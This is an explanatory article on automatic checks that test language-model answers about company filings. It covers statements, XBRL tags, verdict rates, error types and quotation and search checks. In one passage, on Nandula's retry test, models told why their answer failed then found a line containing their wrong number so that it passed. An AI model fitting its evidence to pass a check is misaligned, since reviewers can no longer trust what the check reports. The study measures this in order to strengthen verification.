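# Automatic checks for errors in AI answers about company financial statements

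## Financial statements, filings and the systems that answer questions about them

Automatic checks test a language model's answers about a company's finances before anyone relies on them. For example, someone asks how much a manufacturer spent on research last year. A language model reads the company's annual report and replies with a figure and a page reference, and a second program then decides whether to release the figure. *VeriFin* (Hall, Shome and Eiers, 2026) describes one such checking program and notes that a fluent reply can rest on the wrong year, scale or line of the accounts and still seem plausible. The mistake is hard to trace once somebody has copied the figure into a spreadsheet or a valuation model.

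A *filing* is a report that a company submits to a securities regulator. The *answering model* is the language model that wrote the answer being checked. A *claim* is a single checkable statement in that answer, usually a figure with its company, accounting item, period and unit. *Evidence* means the passages, tables and tagged data that a checker compares a claim against. The *binding* of a number is the company, accounting item, period, unit and scope it refers to, where scope means the whole company or some part of it.

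### The three statements

The SEC's *Beginners' Guide to Financial Statement* (2007), from the US Securities and Exchange Commission, lists four main statements. Three of them carry most of the questions people ask. The income statement covers a stretch of time, usually a year or a quarter. It starts with revenue, takes off costs step by step and ends at net income, the profit or loss. The balance sheet is a snapshot at one date of what the company owns (assets), what it owes (liabilities) and what remains for the owners (shareholders' equity), so that assets always equal liabilities plus equity. The cash flow statement tracks money coming in and going out over a period, under the headings of operating, investing and financing activities. (The fourth statement records changes in shareholders' equity.)

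Here are all three for an invented company, Alder Pumps, in millions of dollars.

| Statement | Item | 2025 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income statement | Revenue | 500 | 450 |
| | Cost of sales | 300 | 275 |
| | Gross profit | 200 | 175 |
| | Research and development | 40 | 35 |
| | Selling, general and administrative | 90 | 85 |
| | Total operating expenses | 130 | 120 |
| | Operating income | 70 | 55 |
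| | Interest and tax | 25 | 21 |
| | Net income | 45 | 34 |
| Cash flow statement | Net income | 45 | 34 |
| | Depreciation added back | 20 | 18 |
| | Increase in inventory | −10 | −4 |
| | Cash from operations | 55 | 48 |
| | Investing: equipment bought | −35 | −30 |
| | Financing: dividends paid | −15 | −12 |
| | Change in cash | 5 | 6 |
| Balance sheet at 31 December | Cash | 55 | 50 |
| | Inventory | 70 | 60 |
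| | Equipment | 205 | 190 |
| | Total assets | 330 | 300 |
| | Liabilities | 140 | 140 |
| | Share capital | 60 | 60 |
| | Retained earnings | 130 | 100 |

Net income for 2025, 45 million, is the last line of the income statement and the first line of the cash flow statement, which converts profit into cash. Depreciation, which spreads the cost of a machine over the years it is used, lowered 2025 profit by 20 million but used no cash that year, so the cash flow statement adds it back. Extra inventory used 10 million in cash but does not yet count as an expense, so the statement subtracts it, leaving 55 million from operations. After spending on equipment and dividends, cash rises by 5 million, from 50 million at the end of 2024 to the 55 million on the 2025 balance sheet. Net income is also added to retained earnings, the profits the company has kept, which come to 100 + 45 − 15 = 130 million.

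A checker can test these links. *FINVERBENCH* (Panda, 2026) measures whether language models can spot a corrupted figure in a set of statements. Several of its planted errors break these links, so that net income no longer matches the cash flow statement or the change in retained earnings, closing cash differs from the balance sheet, or an opening balance differs from the previous year's close. Real companies' statements are more complicated than those of Alder Pumps. For example, share buybacks can also reduce retained earnings.

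### What else a filing contains

Most US public companies file an annual report on Form 10-K and a shorter report, the 10-Q, after each of the first three quarters. (In May 2026 the SEC proposed letting companies replace the 10-Qs with a single half-yearly report, according to Baker McKenzie's *SEC proposes optional semiannual reporting* (2026). It was still a proposal in late November, when Knowledge at Wharton's *How Would Semi-Annual Reporting Affect Firms, Investors, and Capital Formation?* (2026) criticised it.)

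The statements take up a few pages of a 10-K. *How to Read a 10-K/10-Q*, a guide from the SEC's investor education office, goes through the rest item by item. Item 8 contains the audited statements and explanatory notes on matters such as accounting policies, taxes and pensions. The notes also often split results by segment, meaning line of business or region. In Item 7, management's discussion and analysis, executives give their own account of the year. A 10-K may also contain figures that depart from standard accounting rules, and the company must show how each one differs from the nearest standard figure. The chief executive and the finance chief certify the report, and an outside accountant audits the statements, but the SEC does not vouch for their accuracy. A check against the filing can therefore show only that an answer matches what the company reported.

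The same item can appear many times in a filing. Alder Pumps' income statement lists 2025 revenue as 500, in millions. A note in thousands would show it as 500,000, and management might write "$0.5 billion". The income statement also lists 450 for 2024, because statements include earlier years for comparison, and a segment table might divide the 500 into 320 from pumps and 180 from servicing. Hall and colleagues use the example of Apple's income statement for fiscal 2025, which lists total operating expenses of $62,151 million, $57,467 million and $54,847 million for three years side by side. All three figures are correct, but only the first answers a question about 2025. Even "2025" can be ambiguous, because a company's financial year can start on any date.

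### Tagged data

People work out a number's binding from the row label, the column heading and the small print above the table. Software can read it more directly because US companies also file their statements in XBRL (eXtensible Business Reporting Language), a format that attaches a machine-readable tag to each number. The SEC first required XBRL in 2009. Operating companies now place the tags inside the same document that people read, and the SEC's *Staff Interpretations and FAQs Related to Interactive Data Disclosure* (2024) dates the end of that phase-in to September 2021.

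The basic unit is the fact. XBRL International's *XBRL Essentials*, from the body behind the standard, describes it as a value reported against a concept such as "Profit", together with the company, the period and the unit. For Alder's operating income the fact would hold:

- item: `us-gaap:OperatingIncomeLoss`, a code from the standard dictionary of US accounting items
- company: Alder Pumps
- period: 1 January to 31 December 2025
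- unit: US dollars
- value: 70,000,000, with a mark that it is accurate to the nearest million

An XBRL fact is a number with its binding written down. The SEC's *XBRL Glossary of Terms* (2024) explains that values must be given in full, not in thousands or millions, which avoids the confusion of scales on the printed page. A period can be a duration, as here, or an instant, as for cash on 31 December. Further labels narrow the scope to one region or business unit, and a fact without such a label applies to the whole company. Where the standard dictionary has no suitable item, a company may define its own. The free data service described in the SEC's *EDGAR Application Programming Interfaces (APIs)* gathers facts across filings but leaves out company-defined items and any fact that covers only part of a company, so a checker cannot easily fetch those.

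Companies also declare in XBRL how their items add up. Such a *calculation relationship* ties a total to its components and gives each component a weight of +1 or −1, so that

$$\text{total} = \sum_i w_i x_i, \qquad w_i \in \{-1, +1\}.$$

For Alder's gross profit, revenue has weight +1 and cost of sales −1, which gives 500 − 300 = 200. The SEC's *EDGAR XBRL Guide* (2024) requires a company to declare the relationship whenever a financial statement shows two or more items together with their net or total. The declaration follows the company's own layout, so two companies can calculate the same total from different items. In the guide's example, a partnership that omits an intermediate subtotal from its balance sheet declares the grand total directly from the lower-level items.

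These declarations do not cover every sum. A note that totals the revenue of three subsidiaries needs no calculation relationship, because every row reports the same item and only the subsidiary changes. Calculation relationships also cannot cover sums across periods, as Ramanan and Warren (2023) point out in guidance for XBRL International. Opening cash plus the change in cash equals closing cash at every company, but no filing declares this rule as a calculation relationship, so a checker must take it from general accounting knowledge.

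### From a question to an answer

Suppose an analyst asks for Alder Pumps's operating margin (operating income divided by revenue) in fiscal 2025. A typical system answers in four steps.

The first is retrieval. The system cuts the 10-K into passages and table fragments and searches for those that bear on the question. VeriFin's version works out which line items the question needs, here operating income and revenue, and runs a separate search for each, with the period and the statement added to the query. It scores a passage $c$ against a query $q$ as

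$$S(q, c) = \cos(\mathbf{e}(q), \mathbf{e}(c)) + \lambda \, S_{\text{lex}}(q, c).$$

The first term compares embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model computes so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The second term raises the score for exact matches with table row labels, and λ sets its weight. Another model then reorders the best candidates. The search covers only the one filing, which keeps out other companies' figures.

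In the next step, extraction, the answering model picks 70 and 500 from the 2025 column. It then calculates 70 / 500 = 14.0%, either in its own text or by writing a short program. A program prevents arithmetic errors, but as Hall and colleagues observe, the model still chooses the inputs. Last, the model writes a sentence that gives the margin as 14.0% and cites the income statement.

A check can run after extraction, while the 70 and the 500 are still visible as separate numbers, or after the last step, as VeriFin does. A check after the last step examines the answer the analyst would see, and it works with any answering model, including one whose inner steps are hidden. It can use the question, the draft answer and the retrieved passages, and, if the builder supplies them, the full filing, its XBRL facts and calculation relationships, a list of standard formulas and the company's other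 filings.

The checker never has the correct answer. Researchers who test a checker have a reference answer for each question, but Hall and colleagues use theirs only for scoring. In daily use there is no reference answer, because an analyst who had one would not need to ask. The draft is also a poor guide to its own correctness. If a checker searched the 10-K for the draft's figure of 500, it could too easily find a match in the wrong year or the wrong table. VeriFin therefore determines the facts and the formula without using the draft, and compares them with the draft only at the end.

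### Three verdicts and how to count them

A checker returns one of three verdicts on an answer. It *accepts* when the evidence supports the answer, *rejects* when the evidence contradicts it, and *abstains* when the evidence does neither. If the draft gives Alder's 2025 margin as 14.0%, the checker should accept it. If the draft gives 12.2%, the 2024 margin, the checker should reject it. If the analyst asked for an "adjusted" margin that the filing never defines, the checker should abstain. Some cases are undecidable. Panda set aside 119 of 1,942 corrupted sets of statements because the altered line did not appear in the text given to the model, leaving no visible error. Both reject and abstain lead to a *flag*, a mark that withholds the answer or sends it to a person.

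Comparing figures also requires a *tolerance*, the largest difference that a check allows as rounding, because correct figures often don't add up exactly after rounding. In an example from XBRL International's *Requirements for Calculations 1.1*, debtors of €12.1 million and cash of €45.4 million add up to €57.5 million, but current assets are reported as €57.6 million, even though all three figures are properly rounded. VeriFin allows a difference of half a unit in the last reported digit, which is 0.05 percentage points for a percentage with one decimal.

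Measuring how well a checker works requires a test set in which someone has already determined which answers are correct. For example, a test set might contain 100 answers, 80 of them correct.

| | Accept | Reject | Abstain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 60 | 5 | 15 | 80 |
| Wrong answers | 2 | 13 | 5 | 20 |
| All answers | 62 | 18 | 20 | 100 |

The two wrong answers that the checker passed are *false accepts*, and the five correct ones that it rejected are *false rejects*. Four rates follow from the table:

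- *Precision of accepted answers* is the share of accepted answers that are correct: 60 of 62, or 96.8%.
- *Error recall* is the share of wrong answers that the checker flags: 13 + 5 of 20, or 90%.
- *Decision coverage* is the share of answers on which it returns accept or reject: 62 + 18 of 100, or 80%.
- *Release rate* is the share of all answers that it accepts: 62%.

No single rate is enough, because each is easy to raise on its own. A checker that abstains on everything has an error recall of 100% but releases no answers. One that accepts only the three easiest answers may have perfect precision. In the table, 20 of the 38 flagged answers were correct, so if people review the flags, more than half of their work goes to correct answers. None of the four rates shows this directly.

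Decision coverage is the easiest measure to misread, because a high figure can seem to mean that most answers were accepted. Hall and colleagues tested VeriFin on answers from several models to 600 questions about company filings. With answers from Claude Haiku 4.5, VeriFin had 98.8% coverage and accepted 455 answers, a release rate of 76%. With answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, coverage was almost the same at 98.3%, but VeriFin accepted only 35 answers, or 6%. Most of that gap is due to Qwen getting the large majority of the questions wrong, and VeriFin rejected 482 wrong answers. It also rejected 73 correct answers, more than twice as many as it accepted.

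## The errors that occur and the checks that can see them

### How often answers are wrong

In 2023 Pranab Islam and colleagues released FinanceBench, a set of questions about public companies' filings, each with a reference answer and the passage that supports it. GPT-4-Turbo, one of the strongest models of the time, gave a wrong answer or refused on 81% of a 150-question sample, even with a retrieval system. Zhang, Koyluoglu and colleagues (2026) write in *FrontierFinance* that recent models have largely saturated tests of this kind, which ask for a reported figure or a ratio from a table. They add that models may have memorised material from old public tests during training, which makes high scores harder to interpret.

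Newer tests set longer tasks for agents, which are models that choose their own searches and calculations. Vals AI's *Finance Agent v2* (2026) uses questions that a second- or third-year investment banking analyst might have to answer from several filings. Each answer is graded on weighted checks, and it scores zero if it fails any check marked as a dealbreaker. In the final results, dated 29 October 2026, Gemini 4 Argon led with 65.4%. If an answer has to pass every check to count, the best score drops to either 50.88% or 55.79% (Vals AI gives both figures). Accuracy also depends heavily on the task. The best model scored 81.8% on extracting and calculating reported figures, but no model scored above 34.5% on financial modelling.

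Version 2.1 has since replaced that test. Claude Fable 5.2 appears to lead the new version with 69.5%, according to Vals AI's *Vals Index* (2026) of 25 November. The index's columns are unnamed, so their order has to be inferred from its formula. Scores from different versions do not show a trend. In May, Vals AI's *Finance Agent v1.1* (2026) ranked Claude Opus 4.7 first with 64.4%, and the same model scored 51.5% on v2, which is harder and more strictly graded.

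Two other tests give lower figures, partly by design. *BigFinanceBench* (Wang, Meinhardt and colleagues, 2026) contains 928 questions from finance professionals, who first tried each one on several AI systems and aimed for questions the systems would get wrong. One question is whether the software company Dayforce's adjusted operating profit would be overstated if capitalised software spending were treated as a real cost. The correct answer is yes, by $90.1 million. Graders award points for each step of the derivation, and the best of ten agents earned 58.8% of the points. On the open-ended research tasks in FrontierFinance, Claude Fable 5 met 49.2% of the criteria. Samaya AI, the company behind that benchmark, sells a competing system that came first with 56.0%.

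These percentages reflect omissions as well as errors, so none of them is the share of answers containing a false figure. *Fin-RATE* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which tested 17 models on 7,500 questions about 43 companies, reports the two separately. GPT-5 with web search, given the right passage, answered 43% of the single-passage questions fully correctly. Another 41% of its answers were sound but incomplete, and 15% contained a factual error or contradiction. On comparisons between companies, that last share rose to 29%. For human experts it was below 3% on both kinds of question. GPT-5 dates from 2025, so today's models should do better. The distinction still matters for anyone building a checker, because a check on figures can catch a false figure but can detect a missing one only if the checker has independently determined what the question requires.

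Jiang and colleagues also made the models rely on a search system instead of giving them the right passages. No combination of model and search method they tried got more than 27% of answers fully correct. For 57.6% of the questions about several companies, the search found no passages on at least one of the companies, so a model may compare two companies with evidence about only one.

### What went wrong in 190 answers

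Before designing the checking program described in *FinVerify* (2026), Guan, Chen and colleagues studied how agents fail. They examined the 190 answers marked wrong in a public dataset of 357 agent answers to financial questions, produced by five models. Each record includes the agent's tool calls and an explanation of the correct answer. They gave each wrong answer one label, for the earliest cause of the error.

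| Kind of error | Answers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Source: missing, wrong or unsupported evidence | 145 | 76.3% |
| Definition or method: wrong formula or interpretation | 32 | 16.8% |
| Comparability: figures that differ in company, unit, metric or basis | 8 | 4.2% |
| Period: wrong, out of date or not yet available | 3 | 1.6% |
| Arithmetic: wrong sum, sign or accounting identity | 2 | 1.1% |

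A careful reader would miss some of these errors. Asked whether Walmart or Tesla had the lower concentration ratio, an agent compared Walmart's figure for fiscal 2025 with Tesla's for fiscal 2024. Asked how significant Caterpillar's Resource Industries segment was, an agent divided the segment's revenue by total company revenue and got 19.1%. It should have divided by the revenue of all reportable segments, which gives 17.5%, and it had retrieved both totals. Another agent looked up the wrong income table for Walmart and reported that income outside the United States had fallen by 8.9%, when it had risen by 65.6%.

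The exact percentages deserve little weight. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, assigned each label in a single call, and no person checked the labels. The categories also overlap: the Walmart and Tesla error fits the definitions of both "period" and "comparability". Labelling each error by its earliest cause raises the share of source errors, because an agent looks for evidence first. If it fetches the wrong table and then applies the wrong formula, the label records only the wrong table.

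The study described next also found few arithmetic errors, using a different method, which makes the small number here easier to believe. If such errors are generally rare, a checker that only repeats the agent's own calculation will catch very little. It would have found no error in the Caterpillar example, because the division was correct.

### Right number, wrong account

Suppose an answer gives Alder Pumps's 2025 revenue as $450 million. The model copied the number correctly from the revenue row of the 10-K, but it is the figure for 2024. *NumTrace* (Zhu, White and colleagues, 2026) calls an error *right number, wrong account* when the figure is copied or computed correctly but refers to something other than what the claim says.

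Their benchmark measures how common such errors are. It has 540 questions, with answers drawn from a fixed collection of 2,163 documents:

- 120 questions cover debt, earnings per share and fourth-quarter figures in the ordinary financial statements of 30 large US companies.
- 200 cover deferred pay that the same companies owe their executives. Companies report it plan by plan in the proxy statement, the annual filing on executive pay, under a rule called Item 402(i).
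- 220 cover Form 13F, on which large investment managers list the shares they hold each quarter.

The last two groups are included because the meaning of a number is often not printed beside it. On Form 13F, for example, values are in thousands of dollars in reports filed before 3 January 2023 and in dollars in reports filed from that date on. One kind of amendment replaces the earlier rows and another adds to them. When affiliated managers report together, the form's instructions determine whose rows count towards the group's total.

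Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash each answered every question once, through the same four steps of retrieval, extraction, calculation and writing. Each model could run up to six searches per question, with five passages returned per search, and had no access to the web or XBRL tags. A scoring program then judged each numerical claim separately on value, binding and support. A claim passes on *value* if its digits and arithmetic match the cited source, on *binding* if the number refers to what the claim says it does, and on *support* if the source is authoritative and current and backs both the number and its binding.

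GPT-6 Astra was asked how many shares of Take-Two Interactive the investment group Point72 held at the end of 2022, and it answered 256. That number is in a 13F report, so the claim passes on value, and a program that only searched the source for "256" would have accepted it. But 256 is the holding of one firm in the group. The group held 2,854,645 shares across three filers, so the claim fails on binding. It also fails on support because the cited row does not show a group total.

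The same error occurs in less extreme forms in ordinary statements. Claude and GPT both gave ExxonMobil's debt due within a year as $4,892 million, which is only the long-term debt due within a year. The full amount, $4,955 million, also includes $63 million of bank loans. DeepSeek gave the current portion of Microsoft's long-term debt at year-end as $7,832 million, a figure from a first-quarter report, instead of $9,227 million. Claude read a column in dollars as thousands and turned $542 into "$0.54 million". This error counts as a binding error because the value check ignores factors of a thousand.

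If $V_i$ is 1 when claim $i$ passes the value check and 0 otherwise, and $B_i$ is the same for binding, the rate of these errors among $N$ scored claims is

$$r = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} V_i\,(1 - B_i).$$

The two pass rates alone do not determine $r$. In an example from Zhu and colleagues, 90 of 100 claims pass each check. $r$ is zero if the same ten claims fail both checks, but 10% if ten claims fail only on value and ten others fail only on binding. $r$ is the share of figures that a reviewer would wrongly approve by checking only that each number matches its source.

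| | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scored claims | 1,454 | 1,347 | 1,568 |
| Pass on value | 99.0% | 98.8% | 95.2% |
| Pass on binding | 93.8% | 94.7% | 84.6% |
| **Right number, wrong account, as a share of scored claims** | | | |
| All questions | 6.2% | 5.3% | 14.9% |
| Ordinary statements | 1.8% | 0.7% | 5.4% |
| Deferred pay | 1.0% | 0.3% | 6.2% |
| Form 13F | 18.2% | 17.3% | 34.3% |
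| **Right number, wrong account, as a share of failing claims** | | | |
| As scored | 81.8% | 77.2% | 67.5% |
| Without result mismatches | 72% | 62% | 54% |

A claim counts as failing if it fails any of the three checks. In every column, most failing claims have the right number but the wrong account. DeepSeek made the most errors of this kind, but they are a smaller share of its failing claims than in the other two columns because it also made more errors of other kinds.

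The share also depends on a scoring decision. In some calculations, the inputs are copied correctly and the arithmetic is right, but the result still differs from the reference answer. The scorer treats these *result mismatches* as binding errors, on the assumption that the inputs or the formula must have been wrong for the question. For example, one question asked how the value of Jefferies Financial Group's three largest holdings had changed over a quarter. DeepSeek overlooked the largest, an S&P 500 fund, and reported a correctly calculated change for Alphabet shares. The answer is wrong, but the error is not really a mislabelled number. The last row of the table leaves out result mismatches, which removes 39 claims for Claude, 37 for GPT and 103 for DeepSeek. Right-number, wrong-account errors are still the majority, though only by a small margin for DeepSeek.

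On the main financial statements (the row for ordinary statements), the two stronger models made this error in fewer than 2 of every 100 scored claims. The error is much more common on Form 13F, where it is concentrated in questions about group totals. These make up 11% of the questions but 44% of all the right number, wrong account errors. Half of these group-total errors report one filer's own holding as the group's, as with Point72. Claude and GPT made no binding errors on questions from the same form about a single filer's position.

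XBRL tags do not seem to explain the models' good results on statements, because the models never saw the tags and did about as well on deferred pay, which mostly comes from untagged tables. Part of the gap on 13F comes from search. In a separate test with standard queries, the search found all the necessary passages for 57% of questions overall, but for only 10% of those about a manager's three largest holdings.

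Several things limit how well these rates apply to other systems. The figures for the group questions are uncertain because they come from only nine groups. Claude and GPT declined to answer about 17% to 18% of the items asked for, while DeepSeek declined only 3%, which makes the first two look better by comparison. The scorer still makes mistakes, even though Zhu and colleagues corrected it substantially during development. A financial analyst's review of a sample of claims against the filings supported the main finding. Of the 152 claims that the analyst judged to be failing, 131 had the right number but the wrong account.

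A few claims had the right value but the wrong evidence. One agent was asked about a 50% limit in Apple's pay plan for fiscal 2022 and took it from the 2024 proxy statement. The limit was the same in both years, so comparing the answer with a reference value would not reveal the mistake. Using the wrong year's filing will give a wrong answer whenever the figure has changed.

### Matching errors to checks

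A checker can search the cited passage for the number, compare the claim with tagged data, recompute the answer, test it against accounting relationships, or use another model to judge it. Recomputing catches a wrong formula or a wrong input only if the checker selects the formula and inputs independently of the draft answer, as VeriFin does.

Guan and colleagues compared existing methods by the kinds of error each is designed to check for, and only their own program covers all five of their categories. They did not measure how many errors each part of the program catches. They credit LLM judges with partial checks of sources and definitions, but no checks of periods, comparability or accounting. A judge may still catch any of the errors below, but its verdict alone does not show that it checked for them, so the table lists a judge only where the error is in the wording.

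| Error | Example | Can catch it | Cannot catch it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented figure | A model makes up the inputs to a ratio | Searching the passage for each input; tagged data | Repeating the answer's own calculation |
| Wrong period | Microsoft's first-quarter debt given as the year-end figure | Tagged data for the period in the question | Searching the passage for the number |
| Wrong item | ExxonMobil's long-term debt due within a year given as all debt due within a year | Tagged data for the right item; the company's own calculation relationship for the total | Searching the passage for the number |
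| Part given as the whole | 256 shares for the Point72 group | Applying the form's rules on whose holdings count | Searching the passage; XBRL data, which does not cover 13F holdings |
| Wrong unit | $542 read as $0.54 million | Reading the table's unit; tagged data, where the item has a tag | A number search that ignores scale |
| Outdated source | An old Coca-Cola pay plan allows 100%, the current limit is 95% | Checking which version was in force | Searching the cited document |
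| Wrong formula | Caterpillar's segment share, with the wrong denominator | Recomputing with an independently chosen formula | Repeating the answer's own calculation; checking that each input is in the filing |
| Arithmetic slip | 70 / 500 given as 12% | Repeating the calculation | Checking only the inputs |
| Wrong direction | An agent computes −6 for Citibank's pension expense and reports a $6 million increase | Comparing the sign with the wording | Comparing only the size of the number |
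| Missing item | Jefferies' largest holding left out | Working out from the question which facts the answer needs | Checking only the figures in the answer |
| Unjustified wording | 43.3% of Apple's lease obligations described as "the majority" | An LLM judge or a person reading the sentence | Any check of the figure alone |

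## Tracing each figure to the retrieved passage

The simplest check is whether each figure in an answer appears in the passage the answer cites. It needs little accounting knowledge, and ordinary code can do most of it.

### The steps

Suppose an answering model writes that Alder Pumps "spent $40 million on research and development in 2025, up 14% on 2024", and cites the income statement. The check has five steps:

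1. Split the answer into claims. This sentence contains two, an amount and a growth rate.
2. Record the binding of each claim. The amount belongs to Alder Pumps, research and development, the year 2025 and US dollars.
3. Find the cited passage or, better, the table cell where the row for research and development meets the column for 2025.
4. Convert both figures to the same form. "$40 million", a 40 in a table headed "in millions" and a 40,000 in a table headed "in thousands" all become 40,000,000. A figure in brackets becomes negative.
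5. Compare the two figures within the tolerance, and compare the company, item, period and unit as well.

The checker can't trace the growth rate at step 3 because the income statement doesn't print it. The checker can trace the two inputs, 40 and 35, but the calculation must be checked separately.

A language model usually does the splitting, since people and models can phrase the same claim in many ways. *FinGround* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) includes the prompt for its checking program, which has the model record each claim's exact wording and type. For a plain figure, the model also records the value, unit, company and period, and for a calculated figure, it names the implied formula. Guan and colleagues' program in *FinVerify*, the study of 190 wrong answers described earlier, also records the scale, the accounting basis and a word-for-word quotation from the evidence.

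Models also make mistakes when they convert figures. Tesseract Academy's *Does structured data actually help AI read company accounts?* describes a small pilot on the annual reports of three UK companies. One company had negative total equity, printed in brackets. A 30-billion-parameter model missed the minus sign in all six attempts from the document's text, and got the sign right in only one of three attempts from tagged data. On another company's web-format report, it confused pence with pounds in earnings per share every time. Code can apply the rules for brackets and scale consistently if it can find the heading that states the scale.

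The cell in step 3 matters even when the number is right. *Same-Number Citation Swaps* (2026) examines 27 records whose numbers agreed with the answer key but whose citations did not support them. Comparing each number only with the exact cell or stretch of text cited for it caught all 27.

### Quotations that code can confirm

A model that both finds the evidence and decides whether it matches can invent a match. A common safeguard is to have the model quote the evidence word for word, then use code to check that the quotation appears in the source text and contains the number. Guan and colleagues' program discards any quotation that fails either test. The number then has no source, so the checker abstains if the answer depends on it. However, the model also assigns the number's period and unit, which can be wrong even when the quotation is genuine. Guan and colleagues did not measure how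 often such mistakes affected later checks.

The code should not reject a genuine quotation because of a curly quotation mark or a line break. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) gives one workable rule. The code first converts typographic quotation marks and dashes to plain ones and reduces each run of spaces to a single space. The quotation must then appear in the cited passage as one unbroken stretch of at least two words and eight characters. Without a minimum length, a model could quote only the number 40, which would match almost any page.

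Some systems are more lenient. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026), which tests quotations in answers to clinical questions, also accepts a quotation with an ellipsis if at least two fragments of ten or more characters appear in the original order. This would be risky in a financial table because the quotation could join one row's label to the next row's numbers. For example, "Research and development … and administrative 90 85" would pass on Alder's income statement.

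*Show Your Work* (Nandula, 2026) measures how many wrong answers pass a quotation check. The test has 1,000 questions on recent filings by 45 large US companies, with answer keys from the companies' XBRL tags. Ten open-weight models, each small enough to run on a single consumer graphics card, received three pages with each question. For 875 questions, the answer was on one of the pages. For the other 125, the correct reply was "not found". Each model had to give a value, a scale, a page and a quotation. The checker accepted an answer if it had the right format, cited a page the model had seen, quoted that page exactly and included the value in the quotation.

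The best model, Qwen3.5-9B, answered 82.7% of the 875 questions correctly with evidence that passed the check. Another 36 of its answers to those questions passed but were wrong. On questions with an answer on the page, about 95% of its accepted answers were therefore correct. Phi-4 had 151 wrong answers that passed, and only about 77% of its accepted answers were correct. The error rate among answers that pass the same check can therefore vary widely between models.

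Across the ten models, 944 wrong answers to answerable questions passed the check. In 57% of them the digits were right but the scale or unit was wrong, and in 30% the figure came from another period or column of the correct line. Only 13% gave the wrong item. For example, Qwen was asked for Bank of America's net change in derivatives for the first nine months of 2025. It quoted the correct line, "(1,496) 636 (2,874) 3,145", and answered −2,874 million. The correct figure, 3,145 million, was in the next column. The answer passed because the quotation was genuine and contained the number.

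Nandula sent each failed answer back to the model once and told it which test the answer had failed. Accuracy rose by 0.1 to 3.9 percentage points, but the number of wrong answers that passed never fell, and for four models it rose significantly. Of Phi-4's 177 retried answers, 16 became wrong answers that passed. A model can pass the check by finding a line that contains its wrong number, so a pass on the second attempt is weaker evidence of a correct answer than a pass on the first.

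Nandula suggests making the model also quote the column heading and the statement of units, and checking how they relate to the figure. This would address the two largest groups of errors, though the page did not state the units for 30 of the answerable questions. The results come from small models, and an AI assistant did the quality review of the questions. Stronger models copy figures more reliably, but Claude Opus 5.5 made the same kind of mistake in the NumTrace tests when it read $542 as "$0.54 million".

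### How much of the filing to search

When an answer comes without a quotation, a checker can search for the figure itself, either on one page or in the whole filing. Tesseract Academy's *Provenance beats plausibility, but only if you scope it* (2026) compares the two searches, using answers that people had already marked.

The answers come from the public release of FinanceBench, which tested 16 combinations of model and set-up on 150 questions in 2023. Human reviewers labelled 1,135 of the 2,400 answers as correct, 528 as incorrect and 737 as refusals. Tesseract Academy tested its checks, which are plain code, on the 1,617 answers that gave a figure, of which 31.2% were wrong.

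| Check | Share of answers flagged | Share of flagged answers that were wrong | Error recall | Precision of accepted answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | n/a | 0% | 68.8% |
| Figure must be on the evidence page | 39.5% | 45.5% | 57.4% | 78.0% |
| Figure must be somewhere in the filing | 4.1% | 27.3% | 3.6% | 68.6% |
| Figure must be on the evidence page or derivable by arithmetic | 0.6% | 22.2% | 0.4% | 68.7% |
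| Arithmetic written in the answer must be correct | 1.4% | 90.9% | 4.0% | 69.6% |

The page search caught more than half of the wrong answers. It flagged 638 answers, about 290 wrong and 350 correct, and missed about 215 wrong ones. This is a moderate improvement over flagging the same number of answers at random, which would have caught 39.5% of the errors. Withholding the flagged answers leaves a release rate of 60.5%.

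When the check searched the whole filing, the answers it flagged were wrong less often than the average answer, so releasing only the unflagged ones gave slightly lower accuracy than running no check. Tesseract Academy attributes this to the amount of material. The median filing contained 1,270 distinct numbers, compared with 69 on the evidence page. With that many numbers, a wrong figure will often match one by coincidence, and a wrong figure copied from elsewhere in the filing will always match.

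Most of the false alarms occur because many correct answers are calculated, and a ratio or a three-year average may not appear on any page. Among the 51 questions whose reference answer is a single number, 32 of those numbers are missing from the cited evidence for this reason. Tesseract Academy therefore tried excusing a missing figure if simple arithmetic on the cited numbers could produce it. That excused 629 of the 638 flagged answers and made the check useless, probably because there are so many results a figure could match by chance. The 69 numbers on a typical page form 2,346 pairs, and each pair yields a sum, a difference, a product and two ratios, for a total of more than 11,000 results.

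Tesseract Academy also reports that the excused answers were wrong more often than the ones that stayed flagged, 45.8% against 22.2%. The 22.2% is only two wrong answers out of nine, so it is weak evidence.

A live system may not reproduce the 57.4%, because the study checked figures against the page that FinanceBench's annotators had marked as containing the evidence for the correct answer. In daily use nobody has marked the page, and a checker has only the passages that the search returned. Tesseract Academy recommends matching against the retrieved passage, but did not test that. If the search returned the wrong page, a figure copied from it would pass. If it returned ten pages, a wrong figure could match one of several hundred numbers by accident. However, a live system could also avoid some false alarms that the study's check would raise when a correct figure came from a page other than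 the marked one.

The age of the answers also affects how many errors a page search catches. Error recall varied from 31% to 79% across the 16 set-ups, some of which gave the model no document. A model answering from memory tends to invent figures, which a page search catches easily. Current models more often copy a real figure but attach it to the wrong item or period, and the search misses this error if the figure is in the next column of the same page.

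The study lists no individual authors. Tesseract Academy says the code is public and that two commands regenerate every figure, but the text does not name the repository.

### Different checks for different claims

A search for numbers cannot test a claim about who the finance chief is or which quarter profit fell in. Guo and colleagues sort claims into six types and give each its own check. In the table, F1 is the score for detecting wrong claims of each type.

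| Type of claim | Example of an error | Check | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical | Revenue of $42.3 billion, actually $38.7 billion | Match against the table cell | 88.1% |
| Temporal | Revenue fell in the third quarter, actually the second | Extract and compare the period | 92.3% |
| Entity and attribute | Names the operating chief as finance chief | Match the name to the role | 95.6% |
| Comparative | Revenue grew 15%, actually 8% | Recompute the change | 89.7% |
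| Regulatory | Cites a rule that does not exist | Look up the rule in a database | 91.8% |
| Computational | Gross margin of 62.4%, actually 58.1% | Rebuild the formula and recompute | 90.2% |

F1 combines two rates. With $P$ as the share of flagged claims that are wrong and $R$ as error recall, counted by claim,

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}.$$

Overall, precision was 92.7% and recall was 90.2%, for an F1 score of 91.4%. The best of the competing methods, none of which was built for finance, scored 79.1%.

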